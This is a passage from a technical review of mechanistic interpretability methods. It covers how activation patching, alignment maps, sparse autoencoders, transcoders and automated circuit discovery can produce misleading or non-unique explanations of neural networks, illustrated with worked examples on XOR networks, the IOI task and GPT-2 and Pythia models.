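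The two groups largely agree on the data. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time with a direction in the residual stream, but only 4% of the time with one in the MLP. They see the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the margin as a measure, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves it without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the margin in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components that each halved the margin could together change the answer.

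Lin and Liu (2026) later argued, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, that researchers need to state the assumption that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. They call this assumption pathway exclusivity.

### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation (0, 2) doesn't occur on either prompt. However, the distance between patched activations and those that real inputs produce is not enough alone to tell whether a patch is illusory. In the three-activation network, inputs can only produce points on the line (x, 0, x). The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 from that line. Patching h₃, the supposedly genuine carrier, gives (1, 0, 5), which is farther away, at about 2.8.

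The 2026 dose measure, which expresses a patched value relative to a component's values on two prompts, can also miss the problem. Along the patched direction, the new value equals the one that the other prompt produces, so its dose is a normal −1. The abnormal value is in the dormant activation, which the measure would cover only if a researcher thought to apply it there.

Checking whether later components receive an unusual signal is more useful. Makelov and colleagues took the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention between the two names, and measured how much the MLP wrote along it. This amount normally barely depended on the order of the names, but depended on it strongly after the patch, which showed that the patch had opened a route the model scarcely used before.

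Researchers can also choose less risky interventions. Patching a whole component inserts an activation that some real input produced, although it may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the network. Using very similar prompts reduces that mismatch. For ablations, the best-constant method described earlier limits the damage done by the inserted value. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because all updates to a token's vector pass through it, so no earlier component at that token can bypass the patch. They also advise checking which components write to a direction and which read from it, as well as how it affects the output.

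### Testing a whole algorithm

DAS is a method within causal abstraction, an approach that tests whether a simple algorithm describes a network. A researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, then makes corresponding changes to both. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the results always correspond.

A small example is a task with four letters. The correct answer is "true" if the first pair and the last pair both match or both don't, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm first computes whether the first pair matches, called L, and then compares L with whether the last pair matches.

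On the input A A B C, L is true and the last pair doesn't match, so the answer is "false". On D E F F, L is false. If we rerun the algorithm on A A B C but take L from D E F F, both pairs count as non-matching and the answer becomes "true". The researcher makes the same swap in the network, copying the activations assigned to L from the D E F F run into the A A B C run. If the network also answers "true", the swap counts as a match.

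Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that match. It has to be compared with the score a useless assignment would get. If L is true half the time and the inputs are paired at random, half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. An accurate network would therefore score 50% even if the swapped activations did nothing.

According to Wu and colleagues, an algorithm with an IIA of 100% is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. That conclusion depends on how much freedom the researcher had in assigning the variables.

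### When the alignment map does the work

Variables rarely correspond to separate neurons, so researchers transform the activations with an alignment map and then assign variables to the transformed coordinates. After a swap, they reverse the map and run the rest of the network. DAS uses a linear map, essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

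- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

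Under the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so the map can compute any variable the algorithm uses, even if the network never computes it. After a swap, the map can act as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, because it only has to return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

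To test how easily researchers can learn such maps, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on a numerical version of the matching task. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms, as if the variables had become hard to find there, but this drop disappeared with flexible maps. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

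They then tried the IOI task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a flexible map with eight layers reached nearly 100% IIA before training began and at every stage afterward. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a map could still align the algorithm with them. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task.

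Not every attempt succeeded. For an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first input, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map wasn't powerful enough.

One reason to prefer linear maps is that a rotation can't compute much by itself. For example, it can't determine whether two vectors are equal, so if a linear map isolates that fact, the network probably did most of the computation. The Pythia results fit this idea, because IIA with linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss these. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant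 features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Testing on new data also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so the map had partly memorised its training examples. But neither safeguard rules out a dormant pathway. The direction Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP was linear, and they tested it on prompts with new names, objects and sentence templates.

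### Interpretable features in random networks

Feature methods can give false positives too. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether a language model can describe its features. A model describes the texts that activate a feature, and that model or another uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions may suggest that the autoencoder has found concepts the network learned.

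Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the random and trained networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest.

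For comparison, they also replaced each token's initial vector in the trained model with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that the interpretable features in the random networks come from structure in the text. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each word, so its activations preserve some of that structure even though it has learned nothing.

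The descriptions of features in the random networks are accurate, since the features do respond to the texts described, but they aren't evidence of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not show. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, whereas features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in all layers. They call this only a rough measure of abstractness, and they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

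Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they set the directions that features write to random values and kept them fixed. In another, they did the same with the weights that determine when features activate. In a third, they let the written directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

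The comparison matters for mechanism claims because it included interventions. In one test, the researchers replaced some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. On a scale where 1 is best, ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B. The version with limited movement matched them and reached 0.78 in one setting. Autoencoders with completely fixed written directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

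The matching result is less damaging than it may appear, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction. That is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The completely fixed version is the stricter baseline, and ordinary autoencoders did beat it, but random directions still achieved much of the score. The test also trains a mask to choose which features to swap, so it may find useful combinations among tens of thousands of arbitrary directions.

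Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They propose random baselines as a routine check, so that a new method has to outperform a partly random version of itself by a clear margin. They present the results as a criticism of current tests, not of autoencoders in general.

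### Replacement models that take a different route

Some methods replace parts of a network and then study the substitute. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, for example, replaces a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of several later layers. It then traces how features affect one another on a particular prompt. The resulting graph describes the original model only if the replacement computes its outputs the same way the original does.

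*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls this requirement mechanistic faithfulness. Matching outputs can't establish it, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as two sorting algorithms do. The concern also applies to the virtual weights between features, discussed earlier, because researchers calculated them from transcoders.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this failure in a small logical network whose true computation is known. The network computed its answer in several successive steps. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced those steps with a sum of single-step routes, so the resulting explanation hid the intermediate steps.

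A network that checks whether three inputs are all 1 shows how this can happen. It works in two steps:

a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), then y = max(0, a + x3 − 1)

A replacement could skip the intermediate step and compute

y = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

The replacement and the original network agree on all eight combinations of 0 and 1. The replacement might also have a separate feature for a, to reproduce the first layer's output, but its y wouldn't depend on that feature. A graph of the replacement would therefore omit the link from a to y, which the original network uses every time the answer is 1.

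Researchers can expose the difference by making the same intervention in both models. Both return 0 on the input 1, 0, 1, but setting a to 1 changes the original's output to 1 and leaves the replacement's at 0. An unusual input such as 0, 0, 3 can also expose the difference, since the original returns 2 and the replacement returns 1. Agreement on such inputs would be weaker evidence than agreement under interventions, because different algorithms can give the same answer for every input.

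## Can several explanations pass the same tests?

Even a test without the flaws described so far may not settle how a network works, because several explanations can pass it. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions rule out all others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the term from statistics and asked whether the usual tests of mechanism claims identify a unique explanation. They studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

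Having several explanations isn't always a problem, since two researchers may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe the computation in conflicting ways. The conflict can be over which algorithm the network runs or where in the network the algorithm runs.

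### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

Researchers look for mechanisms in two main ways, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In "where-then-what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network's activations for its variables, as in distributed alignment search.

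The two approaches use different tests. A circuit passes if, when run by itself, it gives the same answers as the network. An interpretation of the circuit passes if it is consistent, meaning the value it assigns to each part always follows from the values it assigns to the parts that feed into it. A proposed algorithm passes if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

### Every explanation of an XOR network

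The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute it, then tried both approaches.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections as a standalone network, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then worked through each circuit layer by layer, assigning a logic gate to each neuron in every consistent way. This produced an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

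They started from algorithms, taking two candidate formulas for XOR and trying to match the steps of each to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, some for each formula. They counted only what they call minimal mappings, to avoid listing nested versions of the same mapping separately.

In another network of the same size, one neuron had two possible interpretations. Its activations fell into three groups, for inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. To interpret the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold that divides these three groups into two. A threshold of 0.321 separates the input (0, 0) from the others and makes the neuron a NOR gate. A threshold of −0.003 separates (1, 1) from the others and makes it a NAND gate. The circuit contained a second neuron like this, and whenever one was interpreted as NAND, the other was NOR. The circuit had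 24 consistent interpretations, 12 for each way of assigning the two roles.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as tasks were added, until there were about four gates. They had expected this because a network with more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. Improving training by adding noise to the inputs did less to reduce the number of explanations. It cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

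### What the counts include

These counts are too low in some ways. In the experiments on network size, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. When interpreting circuits, they assigned each gate to a single neuron, although a network could spread a gate over several. They also didn't count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new interpretation.

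But the counts also include some differences that are hard to consider important. In the example network, these two formulas both passed:

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT( (A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B) )

Both map to the same pair of neurons, and they describe the same computation with the neurons' 0s and 1s swapped. The neuron that could be NOR or NAND is a more interesting case, but part of the ambiguity comes from allowing each neuron only two values. If the description allowed three, a researcher could say that the neuron counts the 1s, which covers both interpretations.

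So the XOR network doesn't have 45,000 substantially different mechanisms. But some of the explanations do differ in substance, and two incompatible ones are enough to show that the tests don't identify a unique explanation. In the example network, the first formula passed with its OR step in either of two neurons, so the tests did not determine where that step takes place.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model, but researchers can look for cases where more than one is valid. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. A circuit for the whole network could continue through any of them, so if the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but they think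 anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. The result for multiple tasks suggests one possible reason it might, since language models use the same components for many tasks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two largely different circuits in GPT-2 that pass the same test. They searched for a circuit for the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Each chose the right name in every example when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

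It is less clear that GPT-2 uses both circuits when it runs normally. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit, the rest of the network scored about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit. So the circuits aren't independent routes like those in the network that computes max(A, B), where either route can be removed without harm. The experiment shows that each circuit is sufficient when everything else is inactive, which is stronger evidence that GPT-2 can use each circuit than that it normally does.

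### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The same problem affects the features that researchers use to describe a mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. One reason to doubt this was that a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. For example, earlier researchers found that a feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, split into three more specific features.

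Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations had supplied missing information, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features included one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller dictionary was also noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where that phrase appeared. This suggests that it lacked some information entirely, rather than just representing it more coarsely.

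Besides adding detail, a larger dictionary can combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination and activate only "blue square". Because training rewards having few active features, it favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information.

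To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the larger dictionary's features aren't just sums of simpler ones.

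Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 45 degrees. By this loose standard, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

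Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same subspace each time, so they were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by generating artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each autoencoder had learned a different set.

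This suggests that a claim about a subspace may be safer than one about a single feature, but also weaker. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, so two dictionaries could agree on that subspace without agreeing on much else. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way. Instability matters less for prediction, since removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

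### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several explanations pass the same tests, a researcher could choose the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more component.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a more extreme case. They found a circuit for IOI with only three connections, but they could exclude any one of the three and still find another good circuit, so none of them was individually necessary for the task.

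A bigger problem is that the simplest explanation can be wrong. For the earlier network that checks whether three inputs are all 1, the simpler formula omits a step the network performs. There's also more than one way to measure simplicity. In the example of colours and shapes, the dictionary with six features is simpler if we count features, but the one with nine is simpler if we count how many are active at once. We can reasonably use simplicity to decide what to test next, but it isn't evidence about what the network does.

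### Adding stricter interventions

Another response is to make the tests harder. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA implements only part of the theory of causal abstraction. The full theory would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

A later experiment on a smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, shows how much this can help. Researchers compared two of the network's subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44. Both gave the right answer on all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or making them much larger, didn't clearly separate the two.

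The researchers then changed neurons that each subcircuit shared with the full network. When the new values were in the normal range, subcircuit 34 tracked the full network's response slightly better. More extreme values were less useful for telling the candidates apart. Most candidates passed when the changes were inside the subcircuits, probably because the network's nonlinear function levels off at extreme values, and every candidate failed when the changes were outside them.

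Patching everything outside a subcircuit showed the clearest difference between the subcircuits. If clean values outside the subcircuit can restore the answer in a corrupted run, the subcircuit is missing something that matters. If corrupted values outside it can spoil the answer in a clean run, the subcircuit depends on the rest of the network. Subcircuit 34 did best on both tests, whereas several had perfect scores for necessity and sufficiency.

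However, several versions of subcircuit 34 had the same neurons but different connections, and all of them scored the same. The interventions had helped choose the neurons but not the connections. This is only one tiny network, but it illustrates why researchers should choose interventions on which the remaining explanations disagree. Simply running more interventions may not help. The 159 mappings in the larger XOR network had already passed every swap in the IIA test.

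### Accepting whatever predicts and controls

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict the network's behaviour and change it reliably. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues took this view in the dispute over interpretability illusions. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever works best for the task.

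This is sensible if the researcher only needs to make predictions like those already tested. But explanations that agree on the tested cases can disagree elsewhere. When researchers trained the smaller XOR network without noise, one subcircuit matched the network better under small disturbances to the inputs, while another matched it better on inputs far outside the usual range. This difference did not show up on the four standard inputs.

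Explanations can also lead researchers to make different edits. If two explanations place the same step in different neurons, someone who wants to disable that step needs to know whether changing one neuron is enough. The pragmatic standard therefore works only when researchers say what they want to predict or control, and under what conditions. Even then, successful prediction or control doesn't justify the claim that the network uses the mechanism described.

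### Claiming only what the explanations share

A more cautious researcher could claim only what all the surviving explanations have in common. For the neuron that can be read as NOR or NAND, the researcher would say that it distinguishes inputs by their number of 1s, without naming a gate.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using words grouped by frequency. The circuits differed in structure, but in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

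Chen and colleagues found almost the opposite for IOI in GPT-2. As they collected 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. The two results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues penalised overlap between circuits, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search. A shared core may therefore reflect which circuits a method tends to find, and a search designed to avoid that core may still find a working circuit. Before relying on a core, researchers should try to find a circuit that lacks it.

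The same idea can improve feature dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several autoencoders and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. The chosen features depend less on the random starting point. However, stable features can still be combinations like "blue square", because training rewards every autoencoder for learning them.

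### When two explanations are the same

Before researchers can say what two explanations share, they need a way to decide whether the explanations really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Under this definition, the two XOR formulas that differ only by swapping 0s and 1s are equivalent, provided that researchers may relabel a neuron's values, because any network that implements one also implements the other. NOR and NAND are not equivalent, because a neuron that responds only to the input (0, 0) and gives the same activation for the other three inputs can be a NOR gate but not a NAND gate. The definition would therefore remove some trivial differences from the count but keep the real ones.

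Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. Their method, Congruity, compares two models without needing a description of either algorithm. It makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question, so the variants should have the same interpretation as the original. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of representations into the other.

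If the two models have equivalent interpretations, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. If they don't, it should nearly always be closer. With n rounds and two comparisons per round, let s be the number of times that a model's own variant was at least as close. Then

congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |

In 100 rounds, for example, there are 200 comparisons. The congruity is 1 if a model's own variant is closer in 100 of them, 0.5 if it's closer in 150, and 0 if it's closer in all 200.

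Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks that implemented each one. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method could therefore separate the six algorithms and gave higher scores to pairs that worked in similar ways.

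They then compared trained language models on the IOI task, where earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. This fits the earlier findings, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment because models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their representations alike even if their algorithms differed.

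The method has another problem when used on trained models. Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing components outside the published IOI circuits. If a model has several valid circuits, as Chen and colleagues found for GPT-2, some of those components may belong to another circuit, and changing them might alter the interpretation.

Equivalence also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. Models that give the same outputs are all equivalent if the interpretation specifies only outputs, but almost none are if it specifies every internal value. Sun and Toneva argue that researchers have to choose some level of detail, so a researcher who says that two models share a mechanism has to state the level at which they share it.

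## Do different methods and datasets find the same circuit?

Two researchers can study the same behaviour in the same model and report different circuits because they used different prompts or scored components differently, even if the model produces the behaviour in only one way. Automated methods estimate a circuit from a sample of prompts, so some of the difference may be sampling error.

### Scores, averages and cut-offs

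Automated methods usually describe a circuit as a set of edges, the connections through which one component receives another's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats finding a circuit as a statistical problem. A researcher uses noising to replace the signal along each edge and measures how much the model's output changes. The researcher then averages this score over a dataset to estimate the edge's effect on prompts of that kind, and keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero.

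The cut-off can turn small differences in scores into different circuits. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 5.1 and 4.9, and the cut-off falls between them. If each score's standard deviation across prompts is about as large as its average, then each estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.5. The two edges will come out in the wrong order in about 39% of datasets, assuming their errors are independent. An edge with an average of 10 would almost never drop below either of them. We should therefore expect the strong edges to stay the same across datasets and the edges near the cut-off to change.

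Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for edges in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. Exact scores require two runs of the model for every edge and prompt, so most methods approximate them from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted signals by the gradient of the output. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean, so the approximation adds noise to the variation already present in the model.

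### How much do the circuits change?

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Circuits with edges {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, e, f} share two of six distinct edges, so their index is 0.33, even though each shares half its edges with the other. Two circuits of equal size need to share 89% of their edges to reach an index of 0.8.

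Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a phrase like "lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year. They varied the data by drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats (bootstrap resampling), by generating fresh datasets of the same kind, and by paraphrasing the prompts.

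| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Share of prompts where circuit and model disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. Averaging over only the five model-task combinations with results for all three changes gives overlaps of 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the difference in tasks doesn't explain why bootstrap resampling did worst.

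The low overlap may be partly because some of the circuits were poor. On the IOI task, the bootstrapped circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, compared with 22% for circuits from fresh datasets. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings for this model and task, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms. In GPT-2 Small, where the circuits worked much better, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 for IOI and 1.00 for subject-verb agreement. The latter was the only case above 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

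The choice of method can matter even more than the data. With the data fixed, some settings for the instruction-tuned Llama produced circuits whose overlap with the median circuit was below 0.1. But the methods consistently excluded most of the network. Varying several choices at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 Small produced 330 circuits, and only 464 edges (1.4% of the total) appeared in any of them. The most common edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

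These were all variants of one family of methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. On a copying task in five Pythia models, circuits of equal size from the two methods had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits had accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 and the EAP-IG circuits had accuracies of 0.02 to 0.15, so the disagreement came partly from EAP-IG performing badly at that size. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to reach at least half of the model's accuracy.

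### Reducing the noise in the scores

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separately examines three sources of variation: resampling the prompts, rephrasing them, and differences between individual prompts. For resampling, the paper proposes conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which corrects a flaw in how EAP-IG weights its gradients.

Both methods move the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and from 1 to 4 in the second. The output has a gradient of 2 with respect to this activation until it reaches 1, and 0 after that, so the activation really moves the output by 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 4, by the average gradient, 1, and gives a score of 4. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient during that step, which gives

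1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2

A second activation rises steadily by 3, with a gradient of 1 throughout, so both methods give it a score of 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher, although patching the second would change the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks components correctly when their contributions to the output add up, while EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly.

They tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, drawing four datasets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's, or about as much. They weren't consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour, so this is evidence that CEAP makes the search more repeatable, but not that it finds more faithful circuits.

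Variation between single prompts turned out to be mostly harmless. Wu and colleagues define a circuit's unfaithfulness as

| 1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full model's output) |

where both changes are from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If the full model's output changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.3, the score is 0.4. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.21, the score is 20, although the gap between circuit and model is 0.2 in both cases. In GPT-2 Small, one prompt scored as high as 20 while most prompts with the same template scored low. Such extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's output hardly changed.

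### Why rephrasing is harder

With CEAP, circuits still differ between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates in other tasks and models. They conclude that models use different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because people can phrase it in endless ways.

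This result may not conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets rather than circuits for single prompts. If each dataset mixes templates, averaging can produce similar circuits across datasets even when the model treats the templates differently.

Training a network to have few nonzero weights doesn't seem to solve the problem either. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar loss.

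Wu and colleagues give one example of what can go wrong when a researcher applies a circuit to another template. They took circuits from these two prompts:

- "The senators like to watch television shows and"
- "The teachers the parent"

The two prompts' circuits had 712 and 754 edges and overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.120 more probability than the incorrect ones. The second prompt's own circuit gave a difference of 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit gave −0.224, favouring the wrong forms. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, giving a difference of 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model.

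The two prompts require slightly different computations, even though a person might call them the same task. The second prompt ends with the noun that determines the verb, so the model can read whether the noun is singular or plural from the current token. In the first, attention has to bring that information from an earlier token. Some differences between the circuits found for different templates may therefore arise because the templates require different computations, rather than because the model has redundant ways of doing the same one.

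### When different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits can work the same way despite having a low Jaccard index. Suppose a model answers correctly when the evidence for the right token adds up to at least 3. Edges a and b together contribute 2, and edges c, d, e and f each add 1 on any prompt. The circuits {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, e, f} both total 4, so each works on the other's dataset. The edges they share, a and b, fail alone but succeed with any one of the other four. A search that has to discard some of those four could keep almost any of them.

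The index would still be 0.33 if c and d helped only with the first dataset, and e and f only with the second. Each circuit would then fail on the other circuit's dataset. Researchers have to run each circuit on the other's dataset to distinguish the two cases.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the 75 Pythia circuits described earlier, which came from datasets that differed in how common their words were. Circuits from different datasets overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. But circuits found by repeating the search with new prompts from the same frequency group overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.80, so most of the variation did not come from word frequency.

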